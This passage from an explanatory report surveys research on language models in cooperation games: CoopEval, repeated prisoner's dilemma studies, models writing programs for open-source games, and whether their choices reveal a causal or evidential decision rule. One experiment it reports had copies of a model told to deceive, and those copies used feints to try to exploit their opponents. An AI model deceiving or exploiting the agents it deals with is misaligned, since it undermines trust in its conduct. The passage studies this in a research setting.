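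CoopEval has other limits. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one combination. The models played short, abstract games with stated payoffs, and none had been specially trained or equipped for them. Developers have since replaced several of the models. Kundu and colleagues tested newer ones and again found that almost all defected in the plain prisoner's dilemma, but nobody has repeated the full comparison of mechanisms on the newest models.

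### Other tests of repeated play

Several groups had studied language models in repeated games before CoopEval. Akata and colleagues (2025) covered many two-player, two-act games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Fontana and colleagues (2025) focused on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that earlier models were more forgiving than people and less inclined to retaliate. A forgiving partner is easier to exploit, as the comparison of tit for tat with grim trigger showed.

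CoopEval partly replicates this work. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues had already found that the length of the visible history made little difference, and Pal and colleagues (2026) had found the same for the continuation probability. Unlike the forgiving models, the newer ones defect in a single-round game and need a reason to cooperate. The models that did fairly well with one partner in CoopEval did much worse when their partners changed.

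### Models that write programs

Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner studied program games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. A player who wants to submit a conditional cooperator has to understand the other player's code, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. They asked the models to predict whether each of 239 programs, written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated.

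The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on names such as "tit for tat". Programs that made random choices were harder to classify. These scores are far better than one would expect from the 2013 tournament, where programs that tried to analyse each other failed badly.

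The question was fairly easy, though. Tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all get the same label, because none of them defects against a constant cooperator, but a player deciding whether to defect needs to know which of the three she is facing. The programs' authors also had not written them to mislead a reader.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, each copy could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The copies told to avoid deception imitated their opponents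 most often and relied heavily on defences against exploitation. In simulated populations, the programs settled into approximate program equilibria.

The experiment mainly tests whether models can find and write a good strategy. The researchers set the goals, and an agent following any of the usual decision theories could choose the same program.

### What play reveals about the decision rule

Most of these tests can't distinguish CDT from its rivals, because the theories recommend the same action. The table compares what the two theories recommend to a selfish player with what the models did.

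| Situation | CDT | EDT | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prisoner's dilemma with an unrelated player | defect | defect | nearly all defected |
| A contract that makes cooperation strictly dominant | cooperate | cooperate, unless defecting is a good sign about the others | mostly cooperated |
| Single prisoner's dilemma with a player described as 100% similar | defect | cooperate | six of nine always cooperated |
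| Contributing to the shared pool when p = 0 | contribute nothing | contribute nothing | four of five contributed |

The last row comes from Huynh and colleagues. When there is no risk of a catastrophe, contributing costs the player and helps nobody, so neither theory recommends it and concern for others can't explain it. The standard instructions didn't state a goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut their average contributions from about 20 units to less than 2, while Grok 4.20 still gave almost everything. Some cooperation is apparently a default that models picked up in training, perhaps a habit of dividing a target equally.

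A model can also defect out of habit. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, usually with the conclusion that a rational player defects. A model that repeats this conclusion will look like a CDT agent in that game, even if it would not work out the effects of its acts in an unfamiliar game.

Similarity between models makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because it can give a CDT agent a purely causal reason to cooperate in a repeated game, though not in a single one. If Row knows that she tends to reciprocate, and learns that Column runs on the same model, she has evidence that he reciprocates too. At δ = 0.8, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile for her if the probability that he plays grim trigger rather than always defecting is above 1/7.

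A more informative test would keep the players' similarity fixed and change only what the other player can observe. Suppose a model learns that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. In one version, both move at the same time, and in the other, the copy sees the model's move and matches it. A CDT agent defects in the first version and cooperates in the second, while an EDT agent cooperates in both. Even this test would need unfamiliar games and several wordings, because the model might otherwise repeat an answer it had read.
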